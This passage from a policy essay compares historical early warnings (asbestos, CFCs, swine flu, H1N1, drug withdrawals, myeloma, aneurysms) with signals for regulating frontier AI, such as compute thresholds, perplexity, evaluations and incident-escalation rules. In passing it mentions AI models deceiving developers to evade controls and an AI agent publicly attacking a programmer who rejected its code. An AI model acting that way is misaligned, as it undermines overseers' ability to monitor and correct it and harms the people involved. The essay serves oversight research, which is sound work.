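Asbestos bans could not undo past exposure, and mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace commissioned that study, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

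The long latency also gave the industry an argument that nobody could refute in time. Whenever a study found disease, companies could reply that dustier conditions decades earlier had caused it and that factories were now much cleaner. Murray had offered a version of this argument in 1906. Testing the claim would take another 20 to 40 years, by which time the factories would have changed again. AI developers can make the same reply much more often, since they can say of almost any worrying test that it was done on a model that has since been replaced. Because the reply may be true, a regime needs to decide beforehand who has to prove it.

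### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1974 to 1996

Governments moved much faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and other products. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* traces the case against them to 1974, when the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The United States banned them as aerosol propellants in 1978 (the European Environment Agency dates the ban to 1977), and the European Community agreed to voluntary limits on production in 1979. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls these chemicals, in 1987. Industrial countries stopped producing CFCs in January 1996, according to the Canadian educational group ACER-ACRE.

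The first restriction took about four years, the treaty took 13, and ending production in rich countries took 22. The American ban is the most useful precedent here because the government acted on a chemical argument, about seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. A government has therefore managed to use a pre-harm trigger, one that can fire before anyone has been hurt, at least for a use as dispensable as spray cans.

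The substitutes that industry developed for CFCs probably helped regulators act. But substitutes also existed for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s, and in some cases decades earlier. Asbestos stayed cheap because its makers did not pay for the illness it caused, and industry cartels worked to keep substitutes off the market.

### Alarms that turned out to be wrong

The 2001 volume contains no false alarms, meaning triggers that fire when the danger is absent, so a regulator who read only these histories would conclude that acting sooner is always better. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms and judged that none were valid.

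For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 sequel, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They found 88 and compared each with the current scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had actually taken measures and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the suspected risk was absent.

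Only four cases passed. They classed 28 as real dangers and 32 as undecided. In 11 nobody had regulated anything, in seven the critics had considered only part of the risk, and six were trade-offs in which reducing one risk could increase another. The four false alarms were all American:

- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that came back mild
- the mass vaccination campaign of 1976 against swine flu
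- a 1977 rule requiring a cancer warning on saccharin, based on an effect in rats that does not seem to occur in people
- long reluctance to approve the irradiation of food

Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases is too weak to support their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless, so a case can stay "undecided" indefinitely, as mobile phones and genetically modified organisms do on Hansen and Tickner's list. If half of the 32 undecided cases were harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes scares that did damage without any regulation, such as the false link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network criticised the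 definition as too narrow. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

The evidence about the critics is stronger. Opponents of regulation supplied many of the 88 supposed scares, presumably choosing ones they thought persuasive, and nearly a third were real dangers. The list included damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

The 1976 flu vaccination campaign shows the harm a false alarm can do. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases and six deaths, and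 the disease was several times more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the government spent more than $100 million on the campaign and a further $83 million compensating people who said it had harmed them.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and by most accounts the committee never properly discussed the idea. It should have, because manufacturing the vaccine was the slow step and only injecting it could hurt people. Governments can often begin slow, low-risk preparations on weak evidence and wait for a stronger signal before taking steps that could cause harm.

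### The influenza declaration of 2009

WHO faced a related problem 33 years later, when a new H1N1 influenza virus reached several countries within days. It already had an escalation ladder of numbered phases leading up to a pandemic. IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Pandemic Flu Response* reports that an emergency committee first met on 25 April 2009 and that WHO declared an international emergency. WHO moved from phase 3 to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 on 29 April, and later declared a pandemic.

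Few people who caught the virus needed hospital care, and critics accused WHO of inventing a "fake pandemic" to enrich industry. Its director-general was still rebutting the allegation in March 2011, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). An outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a study of the 1976 affair, reviewed WHO's performance. Its findings, in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), cleared the organisation of malfeasance but criticised much of the design.

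The main fault was that the threshold, WHO's official definition of a pandemic, depended only on how far a disease had spread. One of WHO's web documents, however, described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff later edited some of the online documents to fit the definition, without notice or explanation, which made them appear to be changing the rules in secret. WHO also had no consistent way to describe how severe the outbreak was. Governments had spent a decade preparing mostly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, so their plans assumed a lethal virus when the one that arrived was mostly mild.

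The alarm was correct under the definition WHO was using, because the virus had spread around the world. But the trigger measured only spread, and people also feared severe illness. The CD4 count in HIV had failed in the opposite direction, because it had stayed at reassuring levels while other harms built up.

The committee also found the ladder needlessly complicated, with more phases than distinct responses. WHO had kept the emergency committee's membership secret to protect it from outside pressure, but the secrecy added to suspicions that WHO had something to hide. Fineberg still did not conclude that the alarm had been a mistake. He wrote that the world had been lucky and was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. Over COVID-19, WHO faced the opposite complaint, that it had acted too slowly.

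### Why nobody can compute a rate of lateness

It would be very useful to know how often governments act too late when a real danger has given warning, and how often they act on dangers that do not exist. This would require a count for each of the four cells below, and nobody has a full count for any of them.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Government acted in time** | Quiet successes, mostly unrecorded | False alarms: four confirmed, up to 32 more undecided |
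| **Government acted late or never** | Asbestos and many of the 462 withdrawn drugs | Justified restraint, mostly unrecorded |

The known cases were studied because something went wrong. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards that governments had once regarded as harmless, so all 14 of its histories would show late action even if governments usually act in time. It also acknowledges that most of the contributors had taken part in the events they describe. The drug data are limited in a similar way. Onakpoya and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 2% of new American drug approvals between 1950 and 2011 ended in withdrawal. The rest include harmless drugs, drugs whose risks a new warning label addressed in time, and perhaps some that should have been withdrawn but were not.

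Regulatory successes are hard to recognise because nobody can observe the harm they prevented. In the early 1970s the United States banned meat from sheep and goats with scrapie, a brain disease, from human and animal food. This may have helped the country avoid an epidemic of mad cow disease.

Hindsight distorts how strong early signals look. Onakpoya and colleagues started from each withdrawal and worked back to the first report. At the time, that report would have been one of a great many, and nobody has followed them all forward to see how many came to nothing. Deane's warning looks obviously right today because asbestos turned out to be lethal. The Fort Dix outbreak looked at least as convincing in 1976, when scientists believed that a new flu strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The virus did not return that winter, but if it had, the outbreak would now be a textbook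 example of an early warning.

Even in a single case, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Britain banned asbestos 100 years after Deane's report, 68 years after the 1930 survey and 34 years after general agreement that asbestos caused mesothelioma. People can therefore choose a starting date that makes the government look better or worse.

### How long the delays were and where they arose

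Among drugs launched after 1960 and eventually withdrawn, half took three years or more to be withdrawn after the first report, and a quarter took eight or more. These figures are more reliable than any estimate of how often regulators acted late, because the way the cases were selected makes it impossible to say what share of dangerous drugs were withdrawn late. Those regulators had legal powers, specialist staff and a flow of reports. A new AI regulator with less of each has little reason to expect to act faster. Three years is also a long time in AI, as Amodei's account of its progress in coding suggests.

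WHO's three decisions in five days show that public bodies can act quickly. The International Health Regulations, a treaty in force since 2007, already required WHO to take expert advice before declaring an emergency, and the pandemic alert phases were also in place, so it did not have to invent a procedure after the signal arrived. But declaring an emergency is much easier than banning a profitable product, and the declaration was only the first part of the response.

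Of the four ways of being too late, the third, in which people understood the signal but nobody acted, seems to have done the most damage in the well-documented cases. Action on asbestos was late in several of these ways. Inquiries misread the evidence until about 1930. For the next 68 years, officials knew that the dust was deadly, but they wrote narrow rules, barely enforced them and left out the cancers. That inaction led to the fourth kind of lateness, because a ban could not help people who had already been exposed. Andersen and Clubb write in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* that policymakers often respond to a warning only after somebody has estimated what inaction would cost, which would help to explain such gaps.

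The drug figures make the verdict less certain. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute the delay after a report partly to the difficulty of proving that a drug caused the reaction, which is closer to misreading a signal than to ignoring one. The typical drug was also on sale for longer before the first report of harm than after it. Some reactions are too rare or slow for any system to have found early, but others went unnoticed because nobody was looking or nobody reported them.

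Books about early warnings can include only hazards that somebody noticed early, so they are bound to understate how often regulators were late because nobody measured the signal. Inspectors could walk into an asbestos factory, and any doctor can publish a case report. But much of the evidence about a frontier AI model is held by the company that built it, so unmeasured signals may be a bigger problem for AI than these histories suggest.

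## Choosing which signals to watch

To avoid that problem, a regulator has to decide in advance which signals somebody must collect. Leading signals change before harm occurs, and lagging signals change during or after it. The table lists the main candidates for frontier AI, roughly from earliest to latest. Earlier signals leave more time to respond but are weaker evidence that harm is coming.

| Signal | What it measures | Who holds the data |
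|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power and money that go into a model | The developer; chip and cloud suppliers see part of it |
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do under test | The developer and any outside evaluators it admits |
| Rate of progress | How fast models are improving | Anyone, for released models; the developer, for the rest |
| Safeguard failures | Stolen weights, bypassed restrictions, models evading control | Mostly the developer |
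| Near misses | Events that could have caused serious harm but did not | Developers, security researchers, police |
| Confirmed harm | Deaths, injuries and losses | Hospitals, police, insurers, victims |

### Computing power and spending

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer must obtain the chips and start training before the model exists, so a regulator can learn that a powerful model is coming before anyone can misuse it. Partly for this reason, California's SB 53 defines the models it covers by a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

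Many leading models now fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that this was true of most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count reportedly covers all stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, a regulator who treated 10^26 as the point where danger begins would have missed models at the frontier.

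The main reason is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power. Outsiders had not noticed how far this had gone. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said people generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so a regulator without access to company records has to guess. Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

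Another weakness of spending as a signal is that a company's computing bill also rises when it gains customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of every computing job, so that auditors can see how much computing goes into making models more capable. A company could cheat by mislabelling jobs. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but argue that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

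Compute is still a reasonable way to decide whom to test first. A large training run can justify requiring an evaluation, but a small one should not exempt a developer whose models do well on dangerous tasks.

### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a signal that comes between inputs and capability evaluations. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare how well their models predict text they have not seen. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

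$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central prediction that transformative new abilities will appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what these abilities will be and says that developers may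 not be testing for them today. The best argument for using perplexity is that it may fall before anyone has thought of the right test for a new ability, which existing evaluations would therefore miss.

Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own figures and three objections. One objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply as reported by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability score in the table is Anthropic's index of results on many tests.

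| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A regulator watching only perplexity would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that the two models differ little on this measure, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4o and o3 also have almost the same log-perplexity, but o3's test score is 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little, but these gaps are large.

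Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number through their choices about training and test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its score would be infinitely bad. Auditors would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Even without manipulation, scores are hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any shared limit.

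The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that unused discoveries would pile up and allow a sudden jump if someone broke or relaxed the limit. They still support the proposal, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and others could improve it later.

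Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, which Pachocki did not propose, but weaker against using it as an alarm. A sharp fall in perplexity is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly, although steady perplexity is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Capability evaluations and the rate of progress

Capability evaluations come closer than other leading signals to measuring the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of measuring how much a model raises novices' success rate in a simulated biological attack.

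Developers run most of these tests and hold most of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites. A developer that wants a low score can test briefly, prompt the model badly or choose easy-to-pass criteria. Honest tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score, which makes capabilities harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR, 2026).

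The rate of progress matters because it determines how long a regulator has before AI reaches the next threshold. Outsiders can estimate it from released models, which makes it harder for a single company to hide. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on METR's measure, which is based on the length of tasks AI can complete, also sped up that October, but only by 40%.

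Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain on a benchmark represents the same improvement at the top as at the bottom. An apparent acceleration in capability may therefore be partly an artifact of the benchmark's scale.

OpenAI's perplexity figures are also hard to interpret. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and OpenAI measured it on a small set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that capability measures did not speed up to the same degree, and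 researchers do not agree on why. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes adding internal measures, including the share of AI development work done by AI.

### Safeguard failures, near misses and confirmed harm

Safeguard failures include the theft of model weights, users getting help that a model is supposed to refuse, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Because these failures happen in real use, they are evidence that does not depend on how realistic a test is. The developer usually finds them first, through its own monitoring. The raw count is misleading because a company that monitors less will find fewer failures and look safer, and a rising count may mean that detection has improved. A regulator should ask how much activity the company checked as well as how many failures it found.

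Near misses have a similar reporting problem. In one case, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. Little harm followed, but criminals could have done a great deal of harm with the same access. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), no binding AI rules require companies to report near misses. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide them.

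Confirmed harm is the hardest of these signals to dismiss and often the easiest to defend in court, but it is the last to appear. Even then, investigators may not be able to tell whether the harm would have happened without AI. Confirmed harm is an adequate trigger for action on fraud, but it is useless for a released pathogen because it comes too late.

### How doctors moved the trigger for myeloma

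Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the cells in bone marrow that make antibodies. It often begins as smouldering myeloma, in which abnormal cells are present but the patient has no symptoms. Doctors used to monitor these patients and start treatment only after the disease had damaged an organ. They looked for four signs, known as CRAB: high calcium in the blood, renal (kidney) failure, anaemia and bone lesions. All four are confirmed harm, and some can be permanent.

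In 2014 an international group of specialists added three biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) to the criteria for diagnosing myeloma that needs treatment. A patient now meets the criteria, even without organ damage, if plasma cells make up at least 60% of the marrow, the ratio between two types of antibody fragment in the blood is at least 100, or an MRI scan shows more than one lesion. The group chose these biomarkers because roughly 80% of patients with any one of them would develop organ damage within about two years.

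Doctors treat a reading that nearly guarantees progression as enough by itself, but they need more than one when the readings are lower. *Daratumumab for the Management of Newly Diagnosed and Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma* describes a Mayo Clinic model with three risk factors: plasma cells above 20% of the marrow, an antibody-fragment ratio above 20, and more than 2 grams of an abnormal protein per decilitre of blood. Patients with none of these took a median of 110 months to progress, those with one took 68, and those with two or three took 29. A patient counts as high-risk only with at least two of the factors.

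The AQUILA trial tested whether to move the trigger even earlier. It randomly assigned 390 patients with high-risk smouldering myeloma to monitoring or to daratumumab, an antibody drug, for up to about three years. *Contextualizing results of randomized trials in smoldering myeloma* reports that the trial checked for progression with MRI scans every 6 to 12 months for the first three years. *Smoldering Multiple Myeloma* reports that, after a median of 65 months, the drug had cut the risk of progression or death by 51%. At five years, 63% of treated patients were alive without progression, compared with 41% of monitored patients. Overall, 93% of treated patients and 87% of monitored patients were alive. *Smoldering multiple myeloma in transition* records that US regulators approved the drug for these patients in November 2025.

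Early treatment also did some harm. *Primum non nocere* reports severe side effects in 40% of treated patients and 30% of monitored ones. *Multiple Myeloma Unpacked* reports severe infections in 16% and 6%, respectively. Treating everyone would also have exposed many people to the drug before they needed it, since 41% of monitored patients had not progressed after five years.

*Primum non nocere* criticises the entry rules too. Patients with IgA myeloma could qualify as high-risk if plasma cells made up just 10% of their marrow, so some people with little disease may have had treatment they did not need. The paper also argues that the main result suffers from lead-time bias. Patients treated early will naturally go longer before their first progression, but monitored patients can still take the drug when they progress.

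Survival figures could settle the matter, but the trial was too small to measure survival reliably. *Why We Do Not Recommend That People With High‐Risk Smoldering Myeloma Receive Treatment* also points out that access to good treatment after progression varied widely between countries. In an earlier Spanish trial of another drug, only 28% of the monitored patients received that drug when they progressed, so the trial mostly compared early treatment with never getting the drug. This made it a poor test of waiting to treat until progression.

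The 2014 change has stronger support than the AQUILA change because doctors had followed enough patients to know which readings came shortly before organ damage. Regulators have no such record for AI catastrophes, but they can study smaller steps, such as whether models that score high on hacking tests are later used in real attacks. They can then give more weight to the tests that predict such use.

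### A stress test of AI incident rules

Most AI incident rules are still at the CRAB stage. Gomez and colleagues examined the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found that both usually require harm before a company must report. They then designed their own procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does an exclusion such as military use apply?
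3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, stolen model weights, or a developer losing control of its model?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
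8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The outcome is to escalate the incident to an international response, to issue an alert, or to discard it. A "yes" to question 3 leads straight to escalation. The team applied the procedure to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
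| Moltbook left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
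| Russian military intelligence mass-produced fake news with AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

These results do not measure how reliable the procedure is, because the same team designed it, chose the incidents and made the judgements, and nobody independently decided the right answers. Two of the escalations, for the Grok images and the psychological harm, were also borderline. Under strict scoring, neither case rose above level 3 of 5 in any category of harm. Question 5 requires level 4, and the scale has no way to add categories together.

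The ricin case shows a flaw in the order of the questions. The procedure ruled it out because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Question 3 exists so that officials can act on a weapons threat before they have all the facts, but question 1 can rule out a case before they reach question 3. For the few events in question 3, credible suspicion of AI involvement should be enough.

The exercise was more useful for finding faults in existing rules. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause under-detection:

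- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see thieves copy its weights but never see what they do with them.
- **Judging each incident alone.** One fake image may look minor, while millions of them do severe damage.
- **Using legal tests that nobody can apply quickly.** The AI Act covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a developer has no measurement that would tell it when one has occurred.
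- **Looking for a single event when the harm is continuous.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No particular day marks the start of such an incident.

An always-notify list addresses the first pattern. For example, the International Health Regulations require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for the events in question 3. They consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. The list has to stay short, or officials will start treating its alarms as routine.

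Assessors can address the second by clustering incidents that share a root cause within a set period and judging their total harm. The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance already require firms to do this for computer failures. Doing so across AI developers would require shared definitions and data, and some clusters would still go unseen. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and were found by intelligence agencies and journalists.

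For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance limits. Banks expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set level. An AI regulator would likewise agree on categories of harm, require continuous measurement, and act when the rate rises sharply above its baseline or keeps rising. But the baseline itself may be unacceptable. If 500,000 people a week are already at risk, a rule that responds only to increases would allow that to continue indefinitely. A tolerance limit therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, which the regulator should set rather than the developer.

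Legal tests that nobody can apply need measurable substitutes, agreed before an incident. The EU's finance rules use several, including whether a failure affects more than 10% of users or lasts more than 24 hours.

### When one signal is enough and when two should agree

Suppose two signals each detect 70% of real dangers, each raise a false alarm in 10% of safe cases, and make their errors independently. A regulator who acts when either signal fires will catch $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$ of dangers, with false alarms in $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of safe cases. Requiring both signals cuts false alarms to $0.1^2 = 1\%$ of safe cases, but catches only $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of dangers. The right choice depends on whether missed dangers or false alarms do more damage.

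One signal should be enough when the harm would be irreversible and there is little time to act, as with stolen weights or a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. It should also be enough when the response imposes little burden and is easy to undo. Crossing a compute threshold, or a sudden fall in perplexity, can by itself require a fuller evaluation, because the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary test.

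A regulator should wait for two signals to agree before taking a step that is costly or hard to reverse. One ambiguous test score, for example, should not be enough to withdraw a widely used model. The signals must be able to fail independently. Two question-and-answer tests run by the same developer may both miss the same skill, so a better pair would be a developer's test result and a laboratory trial run by an outside group. The regulator should set a deadline for the second result and require protective steps in the meantime. Otherwise, a developer could prevent action by delaying the test.

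A reassuring signal should not automatically cancel an alarming one. The CD4 count gave false reassurance in HIV, and low training compute is weak evidence that a model is safe if it has just hacked a bank. When two signals that usually move together diverge, as perplexity and capability scores did in 2026, the regulator should find out why before relying on either.

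## Setting the threshold, and changing it

After choosing its signals, a regulator has to decide which readings are bad enough to act on. Any threshold it considers depends on guesses about a few quantities. Arguments about thresholds often sound like clashes of temperament between cautious and relaxed people, but people can argue more usefully if they write these guesses down and debate them directly.

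### A rule for acting now or waiting

Suppose a regulator can intervene now or wait until the next check. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $C$ the cost of intervening, and $L$ the loss if the danger is real and nobody intervenes. Intervening now would avert a share $e$ of that loss, and intervening at the next check would avert a smaller share $f$. Assume for now that the next check will reveal whether the danger is real.

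A regulator who acts now pays $C$ for certain and, if the danger is real, still suffers the part of the loss that the intervention cannot avert. The expected total is $C + p(1-e)L$. A regulator who waits pays $C$ only if the danger turns out to be real, but then suffers more of the loss, so the expected total is $p[C + (1-f)L]$. Acting now is the better choice when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{(e-f)L}$$

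The left side is the odds that the danger is real. On the right, $C$ is what the regulator wastes if the danger is absent, and $(e-f)L$ is the extra damage from delay if it is present.

Take $C=1$, $L=100$ and $e=0.9$. If the remedy will lose much of its power by the next check, so that $f=0.5$, the right side is 1/40 and the regulator should act once $p$ passes about 2.4%. If it will keep nearly all its power, so that $f=0.85$, the right side is 1/5 and the threshold rises to about 17%, even though the danger and the cost of intervening are the same. For an AI model, $f$ stays close to $e$ while only the developer holds the weights, and falls close to zero once the developer publishes them.

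The rule assumes that $C$ is the same whether the regulator intervenes now or later, and that the regulator will act if the next check shows danger. It also requires measuring $C$ and $L$ in the same units, which is hard when $C$ includes delayed medical research and $L$ includes deaths. People who disagree about $L$ will also disagree about the threshold, since raising $L$ from 100 to 1,000 lowers it from 2.4% to about 0.25%.

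The assumption that waiting reveals the truth matters most. If waiting teaches nothing, the regulator will face the same choice later with a weaker remedy, so it should act now whenever $peL > C$. A more realistic case is a test that catches 90% of real dangers and clears 90% of safe models, with the regulator acting at the next check only if the result is positive. The same numbers then give these thresholds for acting now:

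| What the regulator learns by waiting | Remedy fades ($f=0.5$) | Remedy keeps ($f=0.85$) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2.4% | 17% |
| A test result that is right 90% of the time | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Nothing | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Even when a remedy will still work later, a regulator should wait only if it will learn something by waiting. A developer who asks for more time should have to name the study that will settle the question and the date it will finish.

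Different responses also need different thresholds. With $e=0.9$ and $f=0.85$, a precaution that costs 0.05 is worth taking at a probability of 1%, while a measure that costs 10 needs a probability of 67%. In practice, stronger measures usually avert more of the loss, which would lower the 67% figure. Still, the gap between the thresholds is why a regime needs an escalation ladder, with planning and extra security at the bottom and a halt at the top.

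### What an alarm is worth

A regulator sees a model's test result, not the probability that the model is dangerous, and even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. If 50 of 1,000 models (5%) are dangerous, a test with 90% sensitivity flags 45 of them. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe models. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct.

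Such a test is still useful. Before the test, each model had a 5% chance of being dangerous, below the 17% threshold for a remedy that keeps well. After an alarm the chance is 32%, so the regulator should act, even though about two in three alarms will be false. The same alarm would not justify the measure that needs 67%. A second positive result, from a test whose errors are independent of the first test's, would raise the chance to 81%, which is enough to justify that measure.

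The value of an alarm also depends on how common the danger is. If only 1% of models are dangerous, the same alarm is correct about 8% of the time. Nobody knows what share of frontier models are dangerous, and experts' estimates differ widely. A regulator should therefore publish the estimate it used, because people who assume different figures can accept the same test result and still disagree about what to do.

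### The 5.5-centimetre threshold for aneurysms

Doctors set a well-known threshold by experiment for repairing abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the main artery of the abdomen. *The – Not So – Solid 5.5 cm Threshold for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* (Kontopodis, Pantidis and colleagues, 2016) reports that rupture kills about 80% of patients. Surgeons can repair the artery before it ruptures, but the operation also kills some patients. Wider aneurysms are more likely to rupture, so doctors needed to know the width at which operating becomes less risky than waiting.

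The UK Small Aneurysm Trial, which began recruiting in 1991, randomly assigned 1,090 patients with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.5 cm to early open surgery or ultrasound surveillance. According to *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability*, doctors operated on patients in the surveillance group if the aneurysm grew past the threshold, expanded rapidly or caused symptoms. After an average of 4.6 years, early surgery had not significantly reduced deaths. The results were consistent with early surgery lowering the death rate by as much as 25% or raising it by as much as 17%. Of the patients who had early surgery, 5.8% died within 30 days of the operation.

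The American ADAM trial enrolled 1,136 patients aged 50 to 79 who were fit enough for surgery and had aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.4 cm. Half had immediate repair. The others had regular scans, and surgeons operated only if the aneurysm reached 5.5 cm or caused symptoms, according to *Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (2002). Over an average of 4.9 years, aneurysms caused the deaths of 3.0% of the immediate-repair group and 2.6% of the surveillance group. Eleven monitored patients had a rupture, about 0.6% a year, and seven of them died. The American College of Cardiology's *Aneurysm Detection and Management Veterans Affairs Cooperative Study* (2010) cautions that clinics with less rigorous surveillance might not do as well.

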